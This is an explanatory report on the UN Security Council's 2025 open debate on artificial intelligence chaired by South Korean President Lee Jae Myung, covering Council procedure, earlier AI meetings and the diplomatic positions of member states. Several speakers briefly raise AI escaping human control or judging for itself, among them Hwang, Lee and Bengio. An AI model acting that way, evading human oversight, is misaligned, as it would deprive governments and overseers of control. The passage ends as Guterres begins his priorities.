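# The UN Security Council's 2025 Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence, Chaired by South Korean President Lee Jae Myung

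## How the Security Council works and how it came to discuss AI

On 24 September 2025 Lee Jae Myung, the president of South Korea, chaired a meeting of the United Nations Security Council in New York on artificial intelligence (AI) and international peace and security. It was the Council's third formal meeting on AI and its first open debate on the subject, so governments without a seat on the Council could also speak. Only the Council's fifteen members and a few guests spoke at the two earlier meetings, in July 2023 and December 2024. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, briefed the members, and the speeches ran into the following day. South Korea held the Council's presidency that September. *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a preview by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows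 the Council's work, describes the debate as the "signature event" of the presidency.

### Votes, texts and kinds of meeting

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms, and South Korea's term covered 2024 and 2025. A resolution, the strongest kind of text the Council can adopt, needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto a resolution on a matter of substance by voting against it. UN members have agreed in the Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, to carry out the Council's decisions, while the General Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations.

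The presidential statement ranks next in weight. The president issues it in the name of the whole Council, without a vote. All fifteen members have to agree to the wording, so in practice an elected member such as Malta can block a statement as easily as Russia can. Press statements carry less weight and need the same consensus.

The presidency rotates monthly among the members in the English alphabetical order of their names. The president chairs the meetings and may choose themes for some of them, setting out the purpose and questions in a concept note. The Council has no separate agenda item for technology and receives no regular report on it, so it held the two AI briefings under the general heading "Maintenance of international peace and security". Each briefing happened because the government holding the presidency chose the subject.

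The Council and its members can hold several kinds of meeting. Before South Korea's debate, governments had used every kind listed below to discuss technology.

| Kind of meeting | Who speaks | What can come of it | An earlier use for technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Invited officials and experts, then Council members | A public record; the Council may adopt a text alongside | United States, May 2022: technology and security |
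| Open debate | The same, plus UN members from outside the Council | As for a briefing | Estonia, June 2021: cybersecurity |
| Arria-formula meeting | Council members and whomever the hosts invite | No official outcome | Spain and Senegal, 2016: cybersecurity |
| Informal interactive dialogue | Council members and invited participants, in private | No official outcome | Peru, July 2019: drones |
| "Any other business" | Council members, in closed consultations | No public record | Estonia, UK and US, March 2020: a cyberattack on Georgia |

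An open debate allows more governments to speak than a briefing does, but it has no more legal force. Normally fifteen governments may speak at a briefing, while all 193 UN member states could in principle speak at an open debate.

### What the Charter allows, and how something becomes a "threat to the peace"

The Charter dates from 1945, but its articles on peace and security can cover newer technologies because they deal with effects and do not specify the means. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), the fullest study of the Council's record on technology, describes the Charter as "technology-neutral". It cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the rules on force apply "to any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed".

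Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. This gives the Council a sufficient basis for holding a discussion. Article 34, part of Chapter VI on the peaceful settlement of disputes, also lets the Council investigate "any dispute, or any situation which might lead to international friction", to decide whether its continuation is likely to endanger international peace. A dispute between two states over who launched a cyberattack could fall under this article and, by the same reasoning, so could a dispute over an attack that used AI.

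Before the Council can use coercive measures, it must determine under Article 39 that a state has committed aggression or broken the peace, or merely that a "threat to the peace" exists. It may then take the measures in Chapter VII. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force and is the basis for sanctions. Its open-ended list of examples includes cutting off rail, sea and air links, post, telegraph, radio and "other means of communication", a phrase some lawyers take to cover digital networks. Article 42, on armed force, is harder to apply to cyber action because it refers to "air, sea, or land forces", though some argue that its purpose would permit such action. These arguments were developed for cyber operations, and the Council has never tested them on AI.

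The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. A subject becomes one when the Council adopts a resolution saying so, and Security Council Report says such findings are political more than legal. The clearest non-military example is Ebola. In resolution 2177, in 2014, the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security. Six years later, with COVID-19 on every continent, the Council chose milder words. Resolution 2532 called the pandemic "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace", which echoes Article 34 and stops short of finding a threat to the peace under Article 39. COVID-19 was the larger emergency, so severity alone evidently does not determine the finding. It depends on whether nine members want the stronger phrase and none of the five permanent members vetoes it.

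The Council has called an epidemic a threat to the peace, so it could legally say the same of a particular use of AI, or of AI in the hands of a particular group. But governments have been reluctant to use this language even for cyberattacks, which have been an issue for much longer. In September 2022, Albania told the Council that it had broken off relations with Iran over a "heavy cyberattack" on Albanian government systems, an allegation Iran denied. Security Council Report reviewed letters of this kind and found that few invoke Article 39. None of the complaining states in the cases it cites called the incident a "use of force" or an "armed attack", the terms that the Charter ties to forcible action and self-defence.

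### Why most of the early meetings were informal

The Council came to AI through cybersecurity. Spain and Senegal held the first meeting on cybersecurity in late 2016, using the informal Arria format, named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in the 1990s. Security Council Report counts 23 meetings devoted to technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them in the Arria format, which it attributes partly to political sensitivity. Informal meetings don't commit anyone to anything, and they let diplomats hear from engineers and from states outside the Council before taking a position. The other reason is that technology had no standing agenda item, so the attention it received depended on the interests of each presidency.

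Members would also have remembered a failed attempt to agree on a statement about cybersecurity. After the Council's first open debate on the subject, in June 2021, Estonia consulted the other members on a draft presidential statement. Most supported its aims, but they could not agree on how to describe the way international law applies to states' conduct online. Some also feared that a Council text would get ahead of negotiations in the General Assembly, which had been working on the subject since 1998. Estonia dropped the draft. Both issues came up again in discussions of AI.

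China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Council in 2023 that China had been the first to bring AI and similar technologies to its attention, at an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies that China hosted during its 2021 presidency. At the American briefing of May 2022, the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, described how UN mediators were already using AI. In Libya, the UN mission had run "digital dialogues" with more than a thousand participants each, to reach people whom peace talks usually leave out, including women.

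### The British briefing of July 2023

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI itself on 18 July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. The meeting was one of the signature events of the British presidency, as Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted, and James Cleverly, then the UK's foreign secretary, chaired it. Guterres thanked the British for the Council's first "debate" on AI, although the meeting's format was a briefing.

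Guterres gave three reasons why AI would be harder to govern than earlier dangerous technologies, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence* (2023). Powerful models were already available to the public. Unlike nuclear material or chemical agents, AI tools could cross borders and leave almost no trace. And private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. Guterres supported creating a new UN body for AI, possibly modelled on a body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, and he wanted governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning those that operate without human control or oversight.

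Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies would go on deciding how AI developed unless governments built up some capacity of their own, because companies had the computers, the data and the capital. He saw two sources of danger. The first was misuse, since a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make a biological weapon. The second was that nobody properly understood the systems, and he compared developing them to building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". Clark concluded that regulation had to begin with measurement. There were no agreed standards for testing the most advanced models, so officials could not check what companies told them, and he argued that rules written without this knowledge would fail.

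The third briefer, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had a lower opinion of the AI systems of 2023 than the other briefers did, but was more alarmed about AI. He regarded those systems as information-processing tools with no real understanding, so he thought people should never trust them with life-and-death decisions or diplomacy. He also said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. Zeng made the only proposal directly about how the Council itself works, suggesting a working group on AI for peace and security in which experts would advise the members. The Council had not set one up by the time of Lee's debate.

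Members disagreed less about the danger of AI than about which UN body should handle it. Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, opened by reading out a paragraph and then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He argued that AI had developed mainly as a civilian technology and that its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses, so it was premature to treat it chiefly as a security problem. The Council, he said, should be ready to respond to incidents but take care "not to overly securitize the topic", and the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was the better place for a long discussion. Switzerland wanted a more active Council. It said the Council had a responsibility to "proactively monitor" AI and anticipate the risks, but should follow the General Assembly's lead on the legal framework. The two countries were closer in practice than they sounded, because both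 left rule-making to the Assembly and differed only over how much the Council should monitor AI before something went wrong.

Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, raised a more basic objection. He questioned whether AI fell within the Council's purview at all and suggested that experts first discuss it for several years on specialised platforms, where he believed such discussion was already under way (Digital Watch, *Insights from UN Security Council’s AI meeting, key takeaways*). The United States welcomed further talks in the Council, including on when and how to act against governments or armed groups that misused AI. It also warned states not to use AI to censor or repress people.

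China stood somewhere between these positions. According to the UN Security Council's record, Zhang suggested that the Council could study AI in conflict situations in depth, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the subject lay outside its mandate. He complained that certain developed countries were building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological progress of others. Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates both asked for common rules. Mozambique raised the possibility of a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, while the United Arab Emirates added that heavy regulation could hold back research in emerging economies.

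The Council adopted no text. Its next meeting on AI was in December 2023, when Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an informal Arria-formula meeting on hate speech, misinformation and disinformation. The topic reflected concerns raised in July, when Guterres warned that generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, could be "a defining moment for disinformation and hate speech", and the Emirati minister asked for ways to stop AI tools from spreading both. The topic was also easier to defend as Council business than AI in general, because false stories about UN peacekeepers were already damaging missions the Council had sent.

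### The General Assembly moves first

The members who preferred the General Assembly soon had more evidence for their position. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first devoted to AI. The United States drafted it, and it promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that respect human rights and serve development. Resolution 78/311, which China drafted, followed in July and aims to help developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, even though the United States and China were criticizing each other in the Council.

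In September 2024, world leaders approved the Pact for the Future, a broad programme for reforming international cooperation. They promised in the pact to keep assessing the risks of military AI, and agreed in an annex to create a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. According to Security Council Report, an earlier draft also had a separate action point on the misuse of digital technologies, including AI, but negotiators removed it before the summit.

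### The 2024 statement on science, and what members cut from it

Switzerland, which held the presidency in October 2024, chose science in general as its theme, with an emphasis on neurotechnology, meaning devices that connect to the brain and nervous system. Its foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, presided over the meeting on 21 October. According to the UN press service's *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024), the briefers were Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute; two Lausanne neuroscientists, Jocelyne Bloch and Grégoire Courtine; and Amin Awad of a Geneva centre on the governance of armed forces and police. Bloch gave the Council its most concrete account yet of AI doing good. Her team uses one implant to record signals from the brain and another to stimulate the spinal cord. AI decodes the patient's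 intention to move and adjusts the stimulation to match, so that a paralysed person can walk. Geiss said that governments often do not know what is being developed, or by whom. He named artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, as one of the technologies that would affect peace and security.

The arguments that day were mostly about who has the technology. Algeria and Sierra Leone wanted cooperation that would let poorer countries share in scientific progress. Guyana said that most wars take place in countries that do not make the new tools, and asked that the developing world not become a testing ground for their lethal effects. Russia accused unnamed others of entrenching one country's technological supremacy behind "pretty slogans". China said AI-driven algorithms had already caused destruction and civilian casualties in Gaza and Lebanon.

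The Swiss had also brought a draft presidential statement, and its history is the best evidence of what the Council's members would and would not accept. Security Council Report's *Anticipating the Impact of Scientific Developments on International Peace and Security* (2024) traces the negotiation. Switzerland circulated a first draft on 4 October. After one in-person meeting, the diplomats worked by email under a "silence procedure", in which the text stands unless a member objects before the sponsor's deadline. An objection "breaks silence" and reopens the talks. Members broke silence three times before agreeing on a version on 21 October, the day of the Council meeting.

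The largest cut was a paragraph in the first draft that invited the Secretary-General to consider scientific advances in conflict prevention, conflict analysis and mission planning, to cover them in his country reports, and to brief the members on them once a year. It was removed at one member's request. The early drafts also affirmed that the use of scientific advances must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and with human rights law, and they endorsed "responsible and ethical use" guided by equity and solidarity. One member had those references removed too, leaving a general mention of international law and the Charter. The account does not identify the member in either case, so it is unclear whether the same one made both requests.

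Security Council Report later listed other deletions: references to expert advice and to partnerships with scientists, and a commitment to anticipate the effects of science as well as take them into account. The statement therefore had no promise to anticipate those effects, although the meeting was entitled "Anticipating the impact of scientific developments". Several members obtained new language on closing technological divides through training and voluntary transfers of technology, and one wanted an acknowledgement of the General Assembly's own work. This last addition addressed the worry about overlap that had contributed to the failure of Estonia's draft three years before.

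The final text, the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2024), runs to about a page and a half and carries the symbol S/PRST/2024/6. It does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The closest passage is about the convergence of scientific fields, which the Council recognised might bring "an unprecedented acceleration in capabilities and breakthroughs in the current decade", with possible good and bad effects on peace. The only undertaking, at the end, is the Council's "continued commitment to take into account scientific advances more systematically", where appropriate, in line with its mandate, and in so far as the advances affect international peace and security. The statement sets no reporting requirement or deadline.

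The Council adopted the statement without discussion at a separate meeting. The UN's recording, *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security*, lasts two minutes and fifteen seconds. This was the first presidential statement the Council had agreed on the impact of scientific developments, as the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs noted in *Opportunities and risks of science for peace and security*. As of March 2026, it remained the Council's only stand-alone text on technology. All five permanent members had accepted that the Council should pay attention to scientific developments, but not any arrangement that would make it do so.

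### The American briefing of December 2024

Two months later, on 19 December 2024, the United States used its own presidency to hold the second formal meeting on AI, chaired by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state. Guterres gave a darker account than he had in 2023. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), he described recent conflicts as testing grounds for military AI and cited reports that algorithms had already played a part in life-and-death decisions. He asked states to avoid "at all costs" integrating AI with nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons by 2026.

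The two scientists at the table were more optimistic. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the main danger was that a handful of companies would control everyone's "digital diet". He proposed open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, trained jointly in data centres around the world. Meta's own Llama models had been downloaded more than 650 million times. LeCun saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, and told the Council that such systems "cannot really reason or plan". He expected machines to surpass human intellect, probably within a decade or two, but to remain under human control because of built-in guardrails. By March 2026, however, Security Council Report was describing AI agents that reason, plan and pursue a user's goals over many steps as an existing development.

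Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, shared LeCun's concern about concentration, but she wanted governments to pay for computing power, data and basic research so that the public sector had real influence in the field. She also proposed an international AI research institute that would also set norms for responsible use. Neither scientist proposed a specific task for the Council itself.

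Blinken argued that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and that to keep its responsibility for peace it would have to adapt to AI by helping to "set, update and eventually enforce international norms". Unlike the General Assembly, the Council has enforcement powers. No permanent member had previously claimed such a large role for the Council on AI.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, rejected the idea of the Council taking up AI. Part of his speech listed grievances against Washington, including that American officials had blacklisted four Russian technology companies eight days earlier, after sponsoring an Assembly resolution in favour of a "non-discriminatory business environment". Apart from those grievances, he argued that AI is a global issue and that a body of fifteen members is the wrong place to discuss it. He said the Pact for the Future had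 laid out the UN's arrangements for AI and had not included the Council among them. For military uses, he pointed to the group of government experts in Geneva already working on lethal autonomous weapons. He said that group had yet to agree even on terminology, so talk of rules for responsible behaviour was premature.

His first point is serious, and Brazil had made a version of it in 2023. His last point is weaker than it looks. The Geneva group had existed since 2016, and its failure to agree terms in eight years is a reason not to leave the subject there. Its remit also excludes some military uses of AI, such as intelligence analysis, logistics and planning.

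China again did not fully agree with either side. Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang as ambassador, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and attacked the practice of imposing rules written by a few countries, a criticism aimed at Washington and its partners. Unlike Nebenzia, he did not say that the Council was the wrong venue.

Most of the elected members wanted the Council involved in some way, for different reasons. Slovenia said the risks were already present in Gaza, citing reports that AI was helping to pick targets in crowded residential areas. Algeria demanded a binding framework against the misuse of military AI and insisted that developing countries help design any international arrangements. South Korea's ambassador, Joonkook Hwang, said future dangers might come from AI that had escaped human control, as well as from people abusing it. France, a permanent member,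 suggested using AI to monitor sanctions. Like the July 2023 meeting, this one ended without a text.

Five days later, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea. The Assembly affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to military AI. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and dangers of military AI, especially in areas other than autonomous weapons. In committee, 165 states had supported the draft.

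### The last informal meeting before the debate

On 4 April 2025 Greece, France and South Korea hosted an Arria-formula meeting on using "safe, inclusive, trustworthy AI" for international peace and security, with Armenia, Italy and the Netherlands as co-sponsors. Most participants welcomed more work by the Council on the subject, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and several thought AI could help it carry out its existing tasks. They encouraged peacekeeping missions to use AI for early warning and against disinformation. One unnamed member suggested that the whole Council could review new technologies periodically, as some of its committees already do. Another stressed sovereignty and opposed any use of AI to interfere in a country's internal affairs or "social order".

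By late summer, some members still wanted the Council to keep up with AI so that it could head off threats. Others preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised bodies, and Russia in particular objected to anything that might prejudge talks under way elsewhere. On 29 August, Security Council Report wrote in its forecast that South Korea was planning a high-level briefing, the format Britain and the United States had used. By 23 September the plan had changed to an open debate, which at least partly answered the objection that fifteen governments should not discuss a global technology by themselves.

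## What South Korea proposed and what Lee Jae Myung said

South Korea served its third term on the Security Council in 2024–2025, after terms in 1996–1997 and 2013–2014. From early in the term, it pressed the Council to pay more attention to technology, starting with cybersecurity. Joonkook Hwang, then its ambassador, told PassBlue in an interview for *Cybersecurity Threats to Global Peace Top South Korea's Agenda* (2024) that his government would work throughout the two years to build consensus for a larger Council role in cybersecurity. South Korea held the Council presidency twice during the term and chose cybersecurity as its main theme in June 2024 and AI in September 2025.

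### From North Korean hackers to military AI

North Korea explains much of the early interest. According to Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity* (2024), a panel of experts that helped the Council monitor sanctions on the country had been investigating 58 cyberattacks, worth about $3 billion, that hit cryptocurrency-related companies between 2017 and 2023. The money reportedly helped pay for North Korea's weapons programmes. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ran out seven weeks before South Korea's debate on cybersecurity.

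Cho Tae-yul, then foreign minister, chaired that debate on 20 June 2024. According to the United Nations' *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet, Speakers Tell Security Council*, he suggested that the Council ask for a regular report on how cyber threats affect peace and security. He said it could also consider those threats in its existing work, as it does with climate change, and hold meetings on malicious cyber activity to pursue those responsible. Cho also read out the *Joint Statement on the use of Information and Communications Technology* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024) on behalf of 63 states.

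Many speakers wanted the Council to play an active part. Russia and Brazil objected for much the same reasons that they objected to the Council discussing AI, and Egypt added that the Council should not act as a legislature for the UN's members. The regular report never came about.

By then South Korea was also building a reputation in AI diplomacy. In May 2024 it hosted the AI Seoul Summit, a successor to the British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Governments there adopted the Seoul Declaration, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety. On 9 and 10 September, Seoul hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that South Korea and the Netherlands had begun in The Hague in 2023. The first summit had produced a modest "Call to Action" that more than fifty governments endorsed, including China. Kenya, Singapore and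 the United Kingdom joined the two countries as hosts of the second, which produced a longer "Blueprint for Action".

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) is a set of principles and recommendations in twenty points. It is not legally binding. Only three points begin with "commit". In these, the endorsing states promise to keep discussing safeguards such as testing, national oversight and training, to strengthen cooperation on building other countries' expertise, and to continue the dialogue. The other points use the verbs "affirm", "recognize", "stress" or "encourage".

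Some of those affirmations still have substance. The endorsing states accept that international law applies to military AI and that people remain accountable for its effects, because responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". They also accept that "appropriate human involvement" must continue, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force, though the text leaves open what counts as appropriate. The wording on nuclear weapons is firmer. It calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use them. This would cover a system that advises a leader as well as one that could launch a missile. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, identified this passage and those on legal reviews and data governance as potentially important for later rules. The states also affirm that work on responsible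 use should not hamper military research and development.

Sixty-one states supported the document, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* puts attendance at 96 countries, and roughly thirty of the governments present declined to endorse the document. China was the most important of them. Its spokesperson promised to remain "open and constructive" but did not explain the decision, Fox News (2024) reported. Russia took no part in the summit and attacked it in the Council's debate a year later. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, accepted that the organisers would "never have the whole world on board", Joyce Lee of Reuters reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China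 opts out*. The United States also stayed out at the next REAIM summit, in February 2026, where RSIS (2026) counted only 40 endorsements.

"Responsible use" became the central phrase of Lee's speech to the Council, but governments had not agreed on its meaning. Carnegie Council (2024), an ethics institute in New York, noted that the meaning of "responsible AI" was contested. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the Blueprint's version, which also asks for systems that are reliable and easier to explain. South Korea and the Netherlands then took their work to the General Assembly, where resolution 79/239 on military AI drew far more support than the Blueprint had.

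All of this happened under Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol. Lee largely inherited the policy when he took office in June 2025, three months before South Korea took over the Council presidency.

### The concept note

Sangjin Kim, a South Korean diplomat, presented the Council's September programme to reporters at the start of the month. He described the AI debate as a continuation of his country's efforts to draw attention to the security effects of new technology, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for September*. He said that South Korea planned no outcome document because the purpose was an open exchange of views, and that the meeting would not focus on North Korea's use of AI or on American restrictions on chip exports from South Korea to China. Kim answered "Not at all" when a reporter asked whether he would consider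 running a meeting with AI to find a solution to the Council's deadlock over Ukraine and Gaza.

South Korea made its fuller case in a concept note. Five days before the debate, its new ambassador, Jihoon Cha (2025), sent the note to the Secretary-General in his *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, and the UN circulated it as document S/2025/593. The note describes AI as "the ultimate dual-use technology", meaning it has both civilian and military uses. It could help monitor the spread of weapons or help someone design new ones.

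South Korea proposed a limited but "distinct role" for the Council. It said the Council should deal with AI where its use or misuse "intersects with its responsibility", for example by changing the course of a crisis, disrupting a peace process or affecting a peacekeeping mission. This was a cautious answer to members who feared that the Council would take over AI in general. Even a country that objected to a Council debate on AI models would find it hard to argue that the Council shouldn't discuss a threat to UN peacekeepers.

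South Korea also argued that the Council could draw attention to risks that might fall outside the scope of other UN processes. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about duplication, since the government experts in Geneva deal with autonomous weapons and not with risks such as a fabricated video that wrecks a ceasefire. An example of such a gap would have made the argument more persuasive, but the note contains none. South Korea further claimed that the Council could help the UN's work on peace, development and human rights reinforce one another. This claim is weaker, because Brazil and others could answer that a connection with development was a reason to hold the discussion in the General Assembly.

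The note lists three objectives. South Korea wanted leaders to discuss how countries could together increase the benefits of AI for peace and security and reduce its risks. It invited governments to describe their own approaches to responsible development and use, including by their armed forces. And it wanted them to consider what role the Council itself might have. To guide the speeches, it put four questions:

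- How can states use AI to advance peace and security, and how should they guide its development to that end?
- How can the Council help ensure that AI is applied responsibly and lawfully, and that it supports peace processes, peace operations, recovery after conflict and early warning?
- Which risks from misuse are the most urgent, and what can the Council do about them with its existing "tools and mandates"?
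- How can the Council strengthen the work that the UN and others are already doing on responsible AI?

Three of the four questions are about the Council, so South Korea was plainly asking for more than general remarks on technology. But its 2025 concept note didn't propose any answers. Its note for the 2024 cybersecurity debate had suggested possible actions, including regular briefings by the UN Secretariat and attention to cyber threats in discussions of particular countries, according to Security Council Report. The 2025 note gave each speaker three minutes and encouraged joint statements so that as many governments as possible could take part.

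### Lee's argument

Lee spoke to the press for about four minutes before the meeting, as recorded in UN Web TV's *Lee Jae Myung (Security Council President / Republic of Korea) on AI*. He was the first South Korean president to chair a Council meeting, and he called it "especially significant" that this was the first open debate on AI for all UN members, according to the Korea Times' *President addresses AI at UNSC debate, highlighting risks, promise*. He said he had proposed the subject to gather the wisdom of many governments and look for a joint response. He also said that the UN's central concern at its founding eighty years earlier was how to manage nuclear weapons, and that it was now time "to explore new governance structures" for AI, in the wording of TRT World's *South Korea calls on UNSC, global community to unite* (2025).

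Governments actually signed the UN Charter in June 1945, before the first atomic bomb had exploded, but Lee was right that the new organisation turned to the problem almost at once. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy that reported to the Security Council. The commission failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to control the technology or enforce the rules. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping that the Council will govern AI.

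Lee spoke after Guterres and the two scientists. He began by comparing today's AI to "a very cute tiger cub", an image he credited to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI and who is now one of the best-known people warning about it. Lee added that the cub might grow into a predator that devours people, or into a companion like Derpy, the tiger in the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, the United Nations' summary of the debate, gives these remarks a separate paragraph.

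He then compared AI to a knife, which is useful in a chef's hands and dangerous in a robber's. The two comparisons describe different problems. The danger of a knife depends on who holds it, so rules about use are an obvious remedy, but a tiger has a will of its own and may attack even a responsible owner. Lee evidently had both dangers in mind, because he went on to say that AI "may soon be able to judge and decide for itself", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). But his proposed remedy, the "responsible use of AI", fits the knife much better than the tiger. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system follow instructions, a promise to use it responsibly doesn't solve the problem.

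Lee next turned to inequality. He said that AI, used well, could help with low growth and high prices, and with health, food and education. But if countries failed to prepare, he warned, the technological divide could become a "silicon curtain" worse than the iron curtain of the Cold War. The iron curtain separated two armed blocs, so Lee was treating unequal access to AI as a possible source of conflict as well as a development problem. Security Council Report had noted on the eve of the debate that the Council's African members were especially vocal about the digital divide.

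Lee said that if AI destroyed humanity, as many experts warn it might, the cause would probably be that countries had failed to agree on common norms to match the scale of the change. The UN's English transcript uses the word "downfall" for humanity's fate, while the translation in Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate* uses "extinction".

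He nevertheless said that AI was becoming a main source of economic and military power, and that reversing technological progress, as the Luddites had tried to do when they smashed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, was therefore "neither possible nor realistic". This is plausible as a prediction about governments, since few would give up a source of power while their rivals kept it. But nobody that afternoon had proposed giving up AI. Guterres had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons operating without human control, and Bengio had supported international "red lines" against unacceptable risks. Countries can refuse to build particular systems without abandoning the technology, as they have done with biological weapons. Lee did not discuss limits of this kind. He said the only viable choice was to "compete for national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind".

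Lee gave no rule for deciding when competition should give way to cooperation. South Korea had strong commercial interests in AI, and on the same trip Lee signed a memorandum with the investment company BlackRock on AI and renewable energy infrastructure, as Kim Da Un (2025) reported in a government magazine. Chip exports are one area where a country's security policy can hurt another's industry, and South Korea had kept that subject out of the debate's focus. Lee's formula did have a diplomatic advantage, since the United States and China could both accept it without changing what they were doing.

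Lee then turned to international peace and security. He said AI was making armed forces more accurate and efficient in work ranging from intelligence and surveillance to logistics and planning. It could also help prevent conflict by monitoring the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and could speed humanitarian aid. But he warned that if AI escaped human control, it would lead to a "dystopian future" of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, and that an AI arms race could make countries less secure.

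Lee did not mention autonomous weapons or AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, even though South Korea had helped write the Blueprint's careful language on human control. He also did not mention North Korea, the focus of Cho's 2024 speech. This may be because he had proposed exchanges and normal relations with the North in his General Assembly address the previous day.

### What Lee asked the Council to do

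Lee said the Council had actively responded to terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics, then asked it to "once again assess the changing security landscape and seek new collective responses".

His examples leave unclear how much he wanted the Council to do, because it had handled each one differently. On terrorism, it had imposed sanctions and given every state legal duties. On pandemics, it had passed resolutions, including one that called Ebola a threat to the peace. On cyberattacks, it had mostly held meetings. Lee did not say which approach the Council should follow, who would make the assessment, or what evidence they would use. He proposed no draft text, report, working group, further meeting or deadline.

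There is a good case for this restraint. The Swiss text on science had run into trouble less than a year earlier, and a new draft could easily have turned the debate into a quarrel over wording that ended in a weaker text or none. That would have been a poor use of an event meant to bring in governments from outside the Council. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute had given similar advice at the Seoul summit in 2024. He told Joyce Lee that moving "too fast, too soon" carried a high risk that many countries would not want to engage at all. South Korea's own experience also supported restraint, since the Council had not taken up Cho's specific requests on cybersecurity.

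This explains the lack of an outcome document better than it explains the vagueness of Lee's speech, which did not need consensus. Lee spoke "in my capacity as President of the Republic of Korea", the usual way for a chair to separate national views from the Council presidency, so he could have asked for a regular report on AI without committing anybody else. Two speeches later, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, called for regular briefings by the Secretary-General. If the members had ignored a request from Lee as well, South Korea would have lost very little.

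South Korea also would not hold the presidency again before its seat expired that December. Without a report or a scheduled meeting, any next step depended on another member taking up the subject.

Before the meeting, Lee told reporters it was a chance to show South Korea taking the lead in creating a "better world", according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Security Council Open Debate*. Much of his speech accordingly listed what South Korea had already done. Besides the two Seoul summits and the resolution on military AI, he mentioned its support for UN efforts against disinformation aimed at peacekeepers, and a resolution on new technologies and human rights that it had put to the Human Rights Council in Geneva.

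Lee's most definite promise concerned Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes China, Russia and the United States. He said South Korea, which was chairing APEC, was promoting an "APEC AI Initiative" to make AI contribute to prosperity. The day before, he had told the General Assembly that he would present his vision for it at the APEC summit in Gyeongju at the end of October, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *'UN General Assembly Speech' President Lee*. APEC's leaders adopted the initiative at that summit. But APEC deals with trade and growth, so the initiative gave the Security Council no way to act on the military dangers Lee had described.

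## What the Secretary-General and two AI scientists told the Council

António Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi spoke before Lee and were more specific than he was about what governments should do. They disagreed about the main problem. Guterres worried mostly about what armies, governments and propagandists would do with AI. Bengio said that nobody yet knew how to make the most advanced systems safe, whoever was using them. Choi complained that a handful of companies were building AI, nearly all by the same method.

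### Weapons, law and deception

According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres began by saying that AI could help peace efforts by forecasting hunger and displacement, helping to clear mines and identifying where violence might break out. Among the dangers, he said that large models' heavy use of energy and water, together with competition for critical minerals, was creating new causes of tension. He then set out four priorities.

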